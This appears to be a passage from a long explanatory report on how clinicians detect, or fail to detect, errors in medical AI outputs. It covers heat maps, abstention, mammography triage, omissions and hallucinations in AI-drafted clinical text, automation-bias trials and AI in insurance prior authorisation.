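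One puzzle group saw probabilities from a network trained on this type of puzzle, and the other saw explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, so some of the gap between the groups could reflect the kinds of mistake each model made. A failure to recover isn't necessarily over-reliance, because most students would have got these puzzles wrong without any AI.

The LSAT results were clearer and favoured explanations. Students who saw the language model's explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for those who saw explanations written by human experts, 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer, and 47.0% for those who saw probabilities. The differences between the first group and each of the others were statistically significant, and only the first group beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%.

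Cohen and colleagues suggest that students can easily compare a written argument with a written question, but have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The probabilities were also worse in the LSAT experiment, because the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. If the same pattern holds in medicine, written explanations may be more useful for checking a summary of a patient's record than for checking a scan. This is speculative, because none of the participants were clinicians. Language models also express confidence in ordinary prose, which raises other problems.

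### Heat maps and a deliberately biased AI

In medical imaging, the most common explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. A reviewer who sees that the AI has relied on the wrong part of the image is supposed to discount its output.

A University of Michigan team led by Sarah Jabbour tested this idea in a trial published in JAMA in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). After two cases without AI, they saw six with it, three with an ordinary model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants also saw heat maps.

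One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows that the model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such an obvious fault and ignore the predictions.

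| | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. Heat maps reduced the harm from the biased AI by about two percentage points, but this could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points of extra harm to a 7.2-point reduction. Even a 7.2-point reduction would leave more than a third of the harm.

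Without heat maps, most of the harm from the biased AI came from lower specificity, according to The Hospitalist, and adding heat maps barely changed this. The trial is therefore stronger evidence about false alarms than about misses.

### Why a heat map can make a wrong output more convincing

Many image models divide a scan into a grid, calculate how strongly each square supports a finding, and average the results to produce a score. Grad-CAM, a common type of heat map, shows the values of the squares before they are averaged. If four squares have values of 6, 1, 1 and 0, their average is 2, and the heat map is brightest on the square with 6.

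Chapagai and colleagues show that, for this kind of model, the values in the full map always add up to the number of squares multiplied by the score, after subtracting a constant. A heat map therefore contains the same evidence as the score, spread out over the image. A reviewer who sees a high score and a bright heat map may mistake them for two separate pieces of evidence that agree.

A false alarm requires a high score, so some squares must have high values, and the heat map will be bright there too. On a chest X-ray, the bright area usually falls inside the chest whether or not the disease is present. To measure this, Chapagai and colleagues divided the share of the highlighting that fell inside the chest by the chest's share of the image. A value of 1 means the highlighting is spread evenly. For one model, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and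 incorrect flags.

At the original hospital, this measure was no better than chance at separating correct flags from wrong ones for one model, and only slightly better for the other. In Hanoi, it did somewhat better for one model, but still worse than the model's confidence. The relationship also reversed. Among flags with similar confidence at the original hospital, those with highlighting more concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong, whereas in Hanoi more concentrated highlighting tended to accompany correct flags. An error detector that combined confidence with heat maps and was tuned at the original hospital therefore worked worse in Hanoi than one that used confidence alone. Human reviewers could have the same trouble, since many of Li and Steyvers' participants never learned to use a reversed signal.

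Chapagai and colleagues tested no human readers. A radiologist can judge much more than whether the highlighting falls inside the chest, and might notice, for example, that it covers a healed rib fracture. But the maps were often poorly placed even when the disease was real. On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the better model's heat map fell inside the abnormal area 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for points marked by radiologists.

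A misplaced heat map can lead reviewers to reject a correct output. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a lesion that an AI correctly classified as cancer. Seven of the eight readers thought the AI's heat map highlighted the wrong area, and seven kept their original benign diagnosis. This was a single case chosen to illustrate disagreement, but the readers were using the heat map as its designers intended.

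Heat maps show where the evidence for a finding lies, so they may have nothing useful to highlight when the AI has missed a cancer completely. Boxes around suspicious regions have the same limitation.

### Later studies of explanations

Studies since the JAMA trial have mostly found that explanations change clinicians' feelings more reliably than they improve their decisions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with an AI's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with similar parts of the AI's training images, which is closer to how a clinician might justify an estimate than a heat map alone.

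The AI's estimates cut the average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but that further drop could easily be due to chance. Participants became slightly more confident, but explanations had no significant effect on how much they relied on the AI or on whether they relied on it when its estimates were better than theirs.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the AI rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants became less accurate. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit, but participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them had generally improved. The study can't settle whether explanations work, because it had only ten participants and none had trained for the task. But it suggests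 that a hospital could see no average effect while some of its staff got worse.

Cohen and colleagues found a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In a separate experiment, 27 students answered visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

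*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians gave the highest ratings to a box around the finding combined with a written report. Yet half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses across the types of explanation tested, so high ratings are a poor reason to assume that an explanation protects patients.

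Some evidence is more favourable to explanations. Strong and colleagues cite a study that deliberately varied whether the AI's recommendations to clinicians were right. Explanations improved clinicians' overall performance, which included both accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2024 radiography study by Prinster and colleagues, in which explanations based on features of the specific image improved radiologists' accuracy more than explanations based on typical examples. The effect on reliance was largely unconscious, so it is risky to ask radiologists whether an explanation influenced them, even though Nicolson and colleagues' participants seemed to judge this fairly well.

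The type of explanation may account for some of the disagreement. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several of them, explanations that used similar cases or familiar medical concepts were associated with better decisions as well as better ratings. Heat maps and related methods more often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effects on decisions were less clear. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile. They also excluded 90 papers mainly because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

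On current evidence, a hospital shouldn't count a heat map as protection against a wrong output. The heat map may still have other uses, such as helping a radiologist find the area the AI flagged.

### When the AI withholds an output

If reviewers can't reliably spot wrong outputs, another option is for the AI to withhold outputs that are likely to be wrong and leave those cases to the clinician. This is called abstention, or selective prediction. Developers usually test it with a simulation that uses decisions clinicians made without AI for the cases in which the AI would have withheld its output. This assumes that clinicians who know the AI has withheld an output will decide as they would have without AI.

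*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, first posted in 2025, revised in 2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians rated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were, and decided whether to give the standard treatment for each: antibiotics, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) or steroids. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none.

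Each clinician saw nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's scores, and 134 saw a version that withheld some. The AI was wrong about at least one condition in three of these six cases. When a condition's score was withheld, the second group saw the message "the model defers to you" and still saw the scores for the patient's other conditions. Before starting, these clinicians had to confirm they understood that the message could appear whether or not the AI had predicted the condition.

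The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, so that about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. The results below cover only the withheld predictions.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
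| Unnecessary treatments (false alarms) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Necessary treatments not given (misses) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The wrong predictions led clinicians to make more false alarms and more misses. Withholding those predictions brought false alarms back to about the level without AI, but misses stayed as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. Clinicians failed to give 31 of every 100 needed treatments without AI and 42 when the AI withheld its prediction, a statistically significant increase.

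Overall accuracy recovered only partly, from 50% to 55%, and the remaining gap from the 62% baseline could be due to chance. The researchers compared each version of the AI with the baseline but not with the other version, so they did not test whether the improvement was statistically significant.

This trade-off may be bad for these patients. Jabbour and colleagues note that failing to treat a cause of acute respiratory failure may do more harm than treating one that is absent. A patient with untreated pneumonia can deteriorate quickly, whereas an unnecessary course of antibiotics usually does less damage. The same pattern of errors might be acceptable in a setting where treatment is dangerous and delay is safe.

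### Why withholding outputs may cause misses

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the AI had found nothing. All of them had passed the check on what the message meant, but people can answer a question correctly in the instructions and still react differently twenty minutes later.

They also suggest availability bias, the tendency to think something is more likely because it comes to mind easily. Suppose the screen shows a high score for pneumonia, a low score for COPD and a deferral message for heart failure. Pneumonia is now the obvious explanation for the patient's breathlessness, and the clinician may give antibiotics without considering whether the patient also needs diuretics.

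Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because clinicians had to rate all three conditions for every patient, including the withheld one. They also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld something (an average of 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI). So they seem to have taken the message as a sign of difficulty, but it did not make them treat more cautiously.

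The study included 191 physicians and 66 advanced practice practitioners (nurse practitioners and physician assistants), whose medical training is shorter. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points among the practitioners and 10 among the physicians. Withholding the predictions recovered 13 of the 18 points for practitioners but only 2 of the 10 for physicians. Misses remained about 10 points above the baseline in both groups, so longer training did not seem to protect against the increase in misses.

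Experience with clinical decision support tools may have mattered more. When the AI withheld predictions, misses were 13 points above the baseline among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool and two points above it among the 78 who had. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that experienced users may understand an AI's weaknesses better, and cite Li and Steyvers' finding that people can learn when to trust a confidence score.

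That explanation is plausible but weakly supported. The researchers did not test these subgroup differences for significance because the study was too small. The experienced users were also more likely to be older, male and physicians. The question was about "clinical decision support", which can include ordinary prescribing alerts, so a clinician who answered "yes" may not have worked with AI, let alone with a system that withholds outputs.

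The study has other limits. The participants completed an online survey with no real patients at stake, and formal training might have reduced the misses. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have affected the later ones, although it would not easily explain why misses rose and false alarms did not. Some clinicians saw the same patient twice because of a survey error, but removing the repeats did not change the results.

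The system that chose what to withhold was also much better than any hospital could have, because it used the correct diagnoses. A real system would have to rely on something like a confidence score, so it would let some wrong outputs through and hide many more right ones. Clinicians would then lose useful advice, and the message itself might still cause misses.

### Passing uncertain mammograms to radiologists

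A Dutch study shows what abstention could achieve if radiologists read withheld cases as they would without AI. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes the study, in which Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center used 41,469 past mammograms from 15,522 women in the national screening programme.

For each mammogram, the AI produced a probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty. If the uncertainty was low, the AI's decision to recall the woman or clear her was final. Otherwise, two radiologists would read the mammogram as usual. Verboom wanted a separate measure because neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the probability alone is not always a good guide to whether the AI is right.

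The best-performing measure was the entropy of the AI's average probability for the most suspicious region. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is highest when the probability is 50% and falls to zero as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. The researchers chose the cut-offs using data from half of the women and tested them on data from the other half.

| | Two radiologists | AI when certain, otherwise two radiologists |
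|---|---|---|
| Women recalled, per 1,000 mammograms | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected, per 1,000 mammograms | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Mammograms read by radiologists | 100% | 61.9% |

The uncertainty measure separated easier cases from harder ones. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on the mammograms where it was certain and 0.87 on the others. Of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, the AI would have confidently cleared only one. This was an early cancer, visible as calcium deposits, in a 52-year-old woman. One of the two radiologists had also missed it, and the woman was recalled only after a further review.

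For the withheld mammograms, the researchers reused decisions that radiologists had made years earlier, without a message that the AI was unsure. They assumed that such a message would not change a radiologist's decision, which proved false in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. If the message made radiologists miss more cancers, the simulation would not show it.

There are reasons to think the problem would be smaller in breast screening. The Dutch system withholds its whole assessment of a mammogram, so no other scores remain on the screen to distract from what is missing. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in wildlife conservation in which withholding the AI's entire output reduced the harm from wrong predictions. Two radiologists would also read each mammogram for which the assessment was withheld. And cancer was almost as common among the mammograms the system was uncertain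 about (8.6 per 1,000) as among those it was certain about (9.8 per 1,000), so radiologists would not be searching a list with unusually few cancers.

On the other hand, the AI would pass radiologists the cases they find hardest. Verboom told AuntMinnie that radiologists also made more mistakes on the mammograms where the AI was uncertain (Allegretto, *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*). The AI was more likely to be uncertain about mammograms of younger women with dense breasts. In an interview with AJMC (2025), Verboom cautioned that the figures would probably differ in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

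No one would review the 38% of mammograms that the AI handled alone, so if it confidently missed a cancer, no one would notice until the cancer was found some other way. The AI would also make about 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist. Verboom said women might find this approach more acceptable if radiologists checked those recalls as well as the uncertain cases.

Verboom's team is planning a prospective study. To test the assumption behind the simulation, the study would need to compare how often radiologists miss cancers on similar mammograms with and without a message that the AI was uncertain.

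## Errors in text written by language models

A mammography tool gives each examination one score, so a hospital can set a threshold and count the errors on either side of it. A language model writes prose, and its summary of a hospital stay might include twenty correct statements and an operation that never happened, but omit an allergy. In such text, a false positive is an invented or wrong statement, and a false negative is a missing fact that the reader needed.

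A diagnostic suggestion can be both a false positive and a false negative. If a model suggests heartburn for a patient who is having a heart attack, the suggestion is a false positive for heartburn and a false negative for heart attack.

### Why there is no single error rate

Published error rates for clinical text vary widely. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, cite rates of 3% to 47% for omissions and 1% to 42% for hallucinations (statements the source doesn't support).

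Part of the gap comes from what researchers count. The lowest figures come from a study in which 50 doctors checked AI-written notes sentence by sentence and found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, according to *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The highest figures are the share of summaries with at least one error. The two results are closer than they look. If each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, a 40-sentence note has a 45% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853⁴⁰).

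The measured error rate also depends on the standard of proof. Fox and colleagues audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, which draft notes from consultations. AI models proposed thousands of possible errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute the more important ones. Errors that survived appeared in 31.3% of the notes. But in a sample that the researchers reviewed again, the share of notes with a verified error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. The panel upheld 9.3% of proposed errors when given a strict instruction and 79.0% when given a lenient one. A hospital can't compare two vendors' error rates without knowing how each vendor decided what counted as an error.

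Omissions add another problem, because someone has to decide which facts belonged in the text. A companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), found that two AI models grading the importance of the same details agreed barely more often than chance would predict. Models that used a written rubric agreed much more closely.

A single error rate would give a wrong dose and a brusque sentence the same weight, though they are different kinds of error. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) sorts the errors in drafted replies to patients into 59 types, ranging from clinical inaccuracies to the wrong tone.

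### Checking a short discharge summary

Suppose a model has drafted this summary from 60 pages of hospital notes:

> Mrs K, 71, came in with pneumonia of the right lung. She had three days of intravenous antibiotics, then tablets. She fell on the ward on day 2, and a head scan was normal. She is going home on her usual medicines. Her family doctor should repeat the chest X-ray in six weeks.

A reviewer can take the statements one at a time.

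| Statement | Where to look | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia of the right lung | Admission X-ray report | Correct |
| Three days of intravenous antibiotics, then tablets | Drug chart | Correct |
| Fall and normal head scan on day 2 | Incident reports and list of scans | Invented |
| Going home on her usual medicines | Discharge prescription | Wrong: doctors stopped her blood pressure tablet |
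| Repeat X-ray in six weeks | Consultant's plan | Correct |

The draft also omits a nurse's note from day 2, which said that Mrs K coughed whenever she drank and asked for a swallowing assessment. Nobody carried out the assessment. Her next doctor needs to know this, because a swallowing problem can cause pneumonia again. None of the five checks leads to the note, so to find it the reviewer has to read the whole record and decide, for each fact, whether the next doctor needs it.

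Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) also point out in *OmitEHR* that omissions are harder to detect because there is no fixed set of claims to verify. The notes they collected from 5,000 hospital admissions contained 2.9 million sentences, about 580 per admission.

The two kinds of error can overlap. The statement about Mrs K's "usual medicines" is wrong because it omits a change. To reject the claim that she fell, the reviewer has to be satisfied that no page mentions a fall, although searching for the word "fall" is much quicker than reading every page.

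How easy an invented statement is to catch also depends on who is checking. Two of the three scribes in Fox and colleagues' audit wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, and the note described the rash anyway. That clinician could spot the error at once, but the examination would look ordinary to someone who had only the note.

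Most audits find more omissions than hallucinations. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI summaries of patient records in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five hallucinations. The gap was smaller in GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits, where 47% had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier audits of AI scribes but only 23.1% in Fox and colleagues' audit, so which error is more common depends on how researchers count.

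### Help with finding omissions

Bedi and colleagues measured how many omissions clinicians catch in AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays. Three clinicians did 38 reviews unaided and 37 with software that highlighted source sentences it rated as important but missing from the summary. Unaided, they found 50.4% of the omissions. With the software, either the clinician found or the software highlighted 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer (about 11 minutes each).

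The 79.0% may overstate the improvement, because it includes omissions that the software highlighted even if the clinician ignored them. The share that clinicians found themselves rose only to 60.3%, and that rise could be due to chance. In an automated check of the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without the software. On long hospital records, the software had to highlight 62% to 66% of the source sentences to meet its safety target, which would save a reviewer little reading.

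A hospital could instead ask a second model to compare the draft with its source and report problems. Fox and colleagues tested this with pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. When the error was an added or altered statement, eight versions of the checking model gave the faulty note a worse score than the intact one in 79% to 94% of pairs. For omissions, the range was only 50% to 63%, and guessing would achieve 50%.

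Asking the model to look for missing information mostly made it flag more notes, much as a lower threshold would. When one version of the model had to check only whether the source supported the note, it flagged 9.6% of notes with an omission and 8.9% of intact notes. When it also had to look for missing information, it flagged 40.3% and 31.8%.

The researchers got better results by having the model list the facts in the consultation and then check the note for each one. One such method flagged 24.6% of the incomplete notes and 2.7% of the complete ones. Another flagged 36.9% of the incomplete notes and 6.2% of the complete ones, so it still missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions. A label such as "checked by AI" on a clinical summary is therefore much weaker evidence that nothing was left out than that nothing was made up.

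### Draft replies to patients

Physicians often leave errors in AI-drafted messages. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors, and the physicians missed an average of two-thirds of these, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, and only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

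The study shows that a physician's approval is weak evidence that a draft is correct. The physicians didn't also write replies from scratch, so the study doesn't measure how many mistakes they would have made without AI.

Reviewers can be much better at catching errors in other kinds of text. The review *For the record*, which covers AI-written clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. People may notice these errors because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, whereas a language model's mistakes usually read as smoothly as the rest of the text.

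Biro and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that omissions are harder to catch. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians corrected about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. But *For the record* suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to catch because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. The length of the source may explain the difference. A physician can compare a short message with its reply in a minute, but has no quick way to compare a summary with 580 sentences of notes. Testing this would require planting both kinds of error in summaries of long records.

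A reply can omit facts that aren't in any record. A Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors found that AI drafts frequently skipped follow-up questions (Shryock, *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*). If a patient writes about a headache and the draft recommends paracetamol without asking about changes in vision, every statement in the draft may be correct, but it is missing a fact that only the patient knows.

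Staff discard most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts they received. This limits how many errors reach patients, but it doesn't show that staff discarded the drafts that contained errors.

### Deliberately wrong diagnostic advice

The clearest evidence that wrong advice from a language model misleads doctors comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half received the original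 recommendations, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. The effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger than these averages. Half of the second group's cases came with sound advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

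However, the trial had no group without AI, so it didn't measure over-reliance in the strict sense. Some of the gap could come from good advice helping the first group. An earlier trial suggests that this help may be small. Sánchez reports that its 50 physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, even though the model scored 92% on its own. That trial used different cases and an older model, so the comparison is rough.

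Sánchez also points out that every physician in the Pakistani trial had taken the course. The trial therefore shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but not whether the training reduced the effect.

Physicians may have trouble rejecting this kind of advice because checking it takes a lot of work. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but a physician checking a suggested diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning needed to reach one independently. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis, since neither trial tested it. He also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice did similar harm whether physicians thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. If that result holds, telling reviewers that an AI wrote something may offer little protection.

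### What a green rating means

Some systems reduce a language model's assessment to a colour. One is AI Consult, which Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses to check clinicians' notes for mistakes during visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports a study of the tool in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and staff of both OpenAI and Penda were among the study's authors.

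AI Consult runs whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis. Green means the model flagged no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns, which the clinician can choose to read. Red means a safety-critical problem, and the clinician must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing.

Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. That is about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. Slightly fewer of these clinicians' patients later said they were not feeling better (3.8% against 4.3%), but that difference could be due to chance.

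The diagnostic error rate also rose from 20.5% for green ratings to 35.3% for yellow and 46.2% for red. A clinician who took green to mean that the diagnosis was right would be wrong about one time in five. The study's other figures imply that about a third of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error, so a green rating indicates a lower risk than usual, but still a substantial one.

A red alert can concern something other than the diagnosis, such as missing vital signs, and the clinician may correct a diagnosis after seeing the alert. The red figure therefore doesn't mean that more than half of red alerts were false alarms.

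A green rating also depends on choices that the clinician can't see. Penda set the boundaries between colours through the instructions and examples it gave the model. Penda made missing vital signs a reason for a red alert. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history set off so many red alerts that Penda relaxed the rule, so a visit with an incomplete history could get a milder rating. The model reads only what the clinician has typed, so it can't take account of a symptom that the clinician never asked about.

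Clinicians should be told that a green rating means the model found no concern in the notes entered so far, that about one in five visits rated green still had a diagnostic error, and that the rating can't reflect anything missing from the notes.

### Putting doubt into words

Many AI products carry a general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". If the disclaimer appears on every draft, it can't help a reviewer decide which drafts to doubt. Its likelihood ratio, the measure used earlier for test results, is 1 because it is equally common on sound and faulty drafts.

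A general warning might still make people more careful. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warnings reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted. But the task was unfamiliar to those participants, and a doctor who has seen the same warning on thousands of drafts may no longer read it.

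The evidence is better for warnings tied to a particular case. In a 2026 follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. The researchers averaged the ratings from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

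Both groups received wrong advice, so the trial tests a remedy rather than repeating the earlier comparison. It also can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the ratings. The ratings seem more likely to have helped, because only they could help a physician identify which recommendations to doubt. They might work less well in a clinic, because the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may detect a planted error more easily than one they would have made themselves.

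The way a model presents its reasoning can also affect how much people rely on it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy the most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A list suggests that the diagnosis is uncertain, but it doesn't show the reader which step of the reasoning to check.

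In Mrs K's summary, a useful warning, such as "No source found for the fall on day 2" or "The discharge prescription does not match her usual medicines", would be attached to the claim in question, so the reviewer would know what to check and where the problem lies. Bedi and colleagues' software similarly flags individual sentences, and it flagged 88% of the unsupported sentences that clinicians had identified in 46 documents. Withholding every summary that might contain an unsupported sentence would instead have meant rejecting 28% to 84% of summaries, many of them sound.

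Specific warnings may make text without a warning look safe. In Bedi and colleagues' test, about one in eight unsupported sentences had no flag. In the mammogram experiments, readers missed more cancers when the AI marked nothing, and reviewers could respond to unmarked sentences in the same way. A tool that flags sentences should therefore also report the share of errors it fails to flag.

Words such as "probably" need checking against results, just as numerical scores do. If only 60% of the statements a model marks "probably" are correct, reviewers should know that figure. Without it, they can judge those statements only by their tone. Sánchez suggests that fluent, assured language may convey more confidence than the evidence supports, but found no study that tested this directly.

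A statement of what the model didn't check would help most with omissions. If the draft were marked "Nursing notes not included", Mrs K's reviewer could go straight to those pages and would probably find the swallowing problem. The software should produce this statement from a log of the files it gave the model, because the model's own description of what it read could also be wrong.

### How often models guess

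Models differ widely in how often they give an answer when they should say they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed on, out of those it couldn't answer correctly. The figures below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

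| Model | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A model with a lower guessing rate doesn't necessarily give more reliable answers. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other ten. It gives about six wrong answers, which are about 6% of all its answers. A second model answers only 50 correctly and guesses wrongly on 11% of the other 50. It also gives about six wrong answers, but they are 10% of its answers. Someone reviewing a single answer needs to know the percentage of the model's answers that are wrong, which is the equivalent of a false discovery rate.

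The second model would also leave about 44 questions unanswered, compared with four for the first. Whether that is safer depends on what the clinician does when the model gives no answer. Because AA-Omniscience tests how well a model recalls facts, its results are more relevant to diagnostic advice than to summaries, where the facts are in the record and the model may leave them out.

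## Insurance review and the clinician's sign-off

Insurers also have clinicians review AI outputs when deciding whether to pay for treatment. In prior authorisation, a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. In claims review, the insurer checks the bill afterwards, often before paying it. A wrong refusal before treatment can leave a patient without care, while one after treatment leaves somebody with an unpaid bill.

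AI can approve simple requests on its own, route the rest to a clinician, summarise the record for that clinician, and recommend a decision. Even if it only writes the summary, an invented symptom or a missing test result can mislead a reviewer who doesn't open the full record.

### What "positive" means in a coverage decision

A mammography tool looks for cancer, so everyone agrees on what a positive is. An insurer's system could be built to find either requests that fail the coverage criteria or requests that meet them, and that choice determines which errors are false positives and which are false negatives.

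| | System flags requests to refuse | System flags requests to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a valid request as failing the criteria | False positive | False negative |
| Treats a failing request as valid | False negative | False positive |

The error in the first row may deny patients care they are entitled to, and the error in the second means the insurer pays for care outside the rules. A vendor that advertises "few false positives" could mean either few wrong refusals or few wrong approvals, so a reviewer should ask which. From here on, a flagged request is one that the system has classified as failing the criteria.

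The submitted file can also support a refusal even though the patient qualifies for coverage. Suppose a doctor forgets to attach the scan that shows a spinal fracture, so the request fails for lack of evidence. An auditor who checks the decision against the submitted file will call it correct, while one who obtains the scan will call it a false alarm. Anyone who reports an error rate for coverage decisions therefore needs to state what the auditors compared the decisions with.

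### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds, and is due to run until the end of 2031.

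One technology company handles the requests in each state. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company uses "enhanced technology" and its own clinicians to check each request against Medicare's existing criteria, normally within three days. Before refusing a request, the company must have a clinician review it and confirm that it doesn't meet the criteria. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* doesn't require this review for approvals, and states that the aim is "auto-approvals" wherever possible.

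A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. A doctor can also treat the patient without prior authorisation, in which case the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

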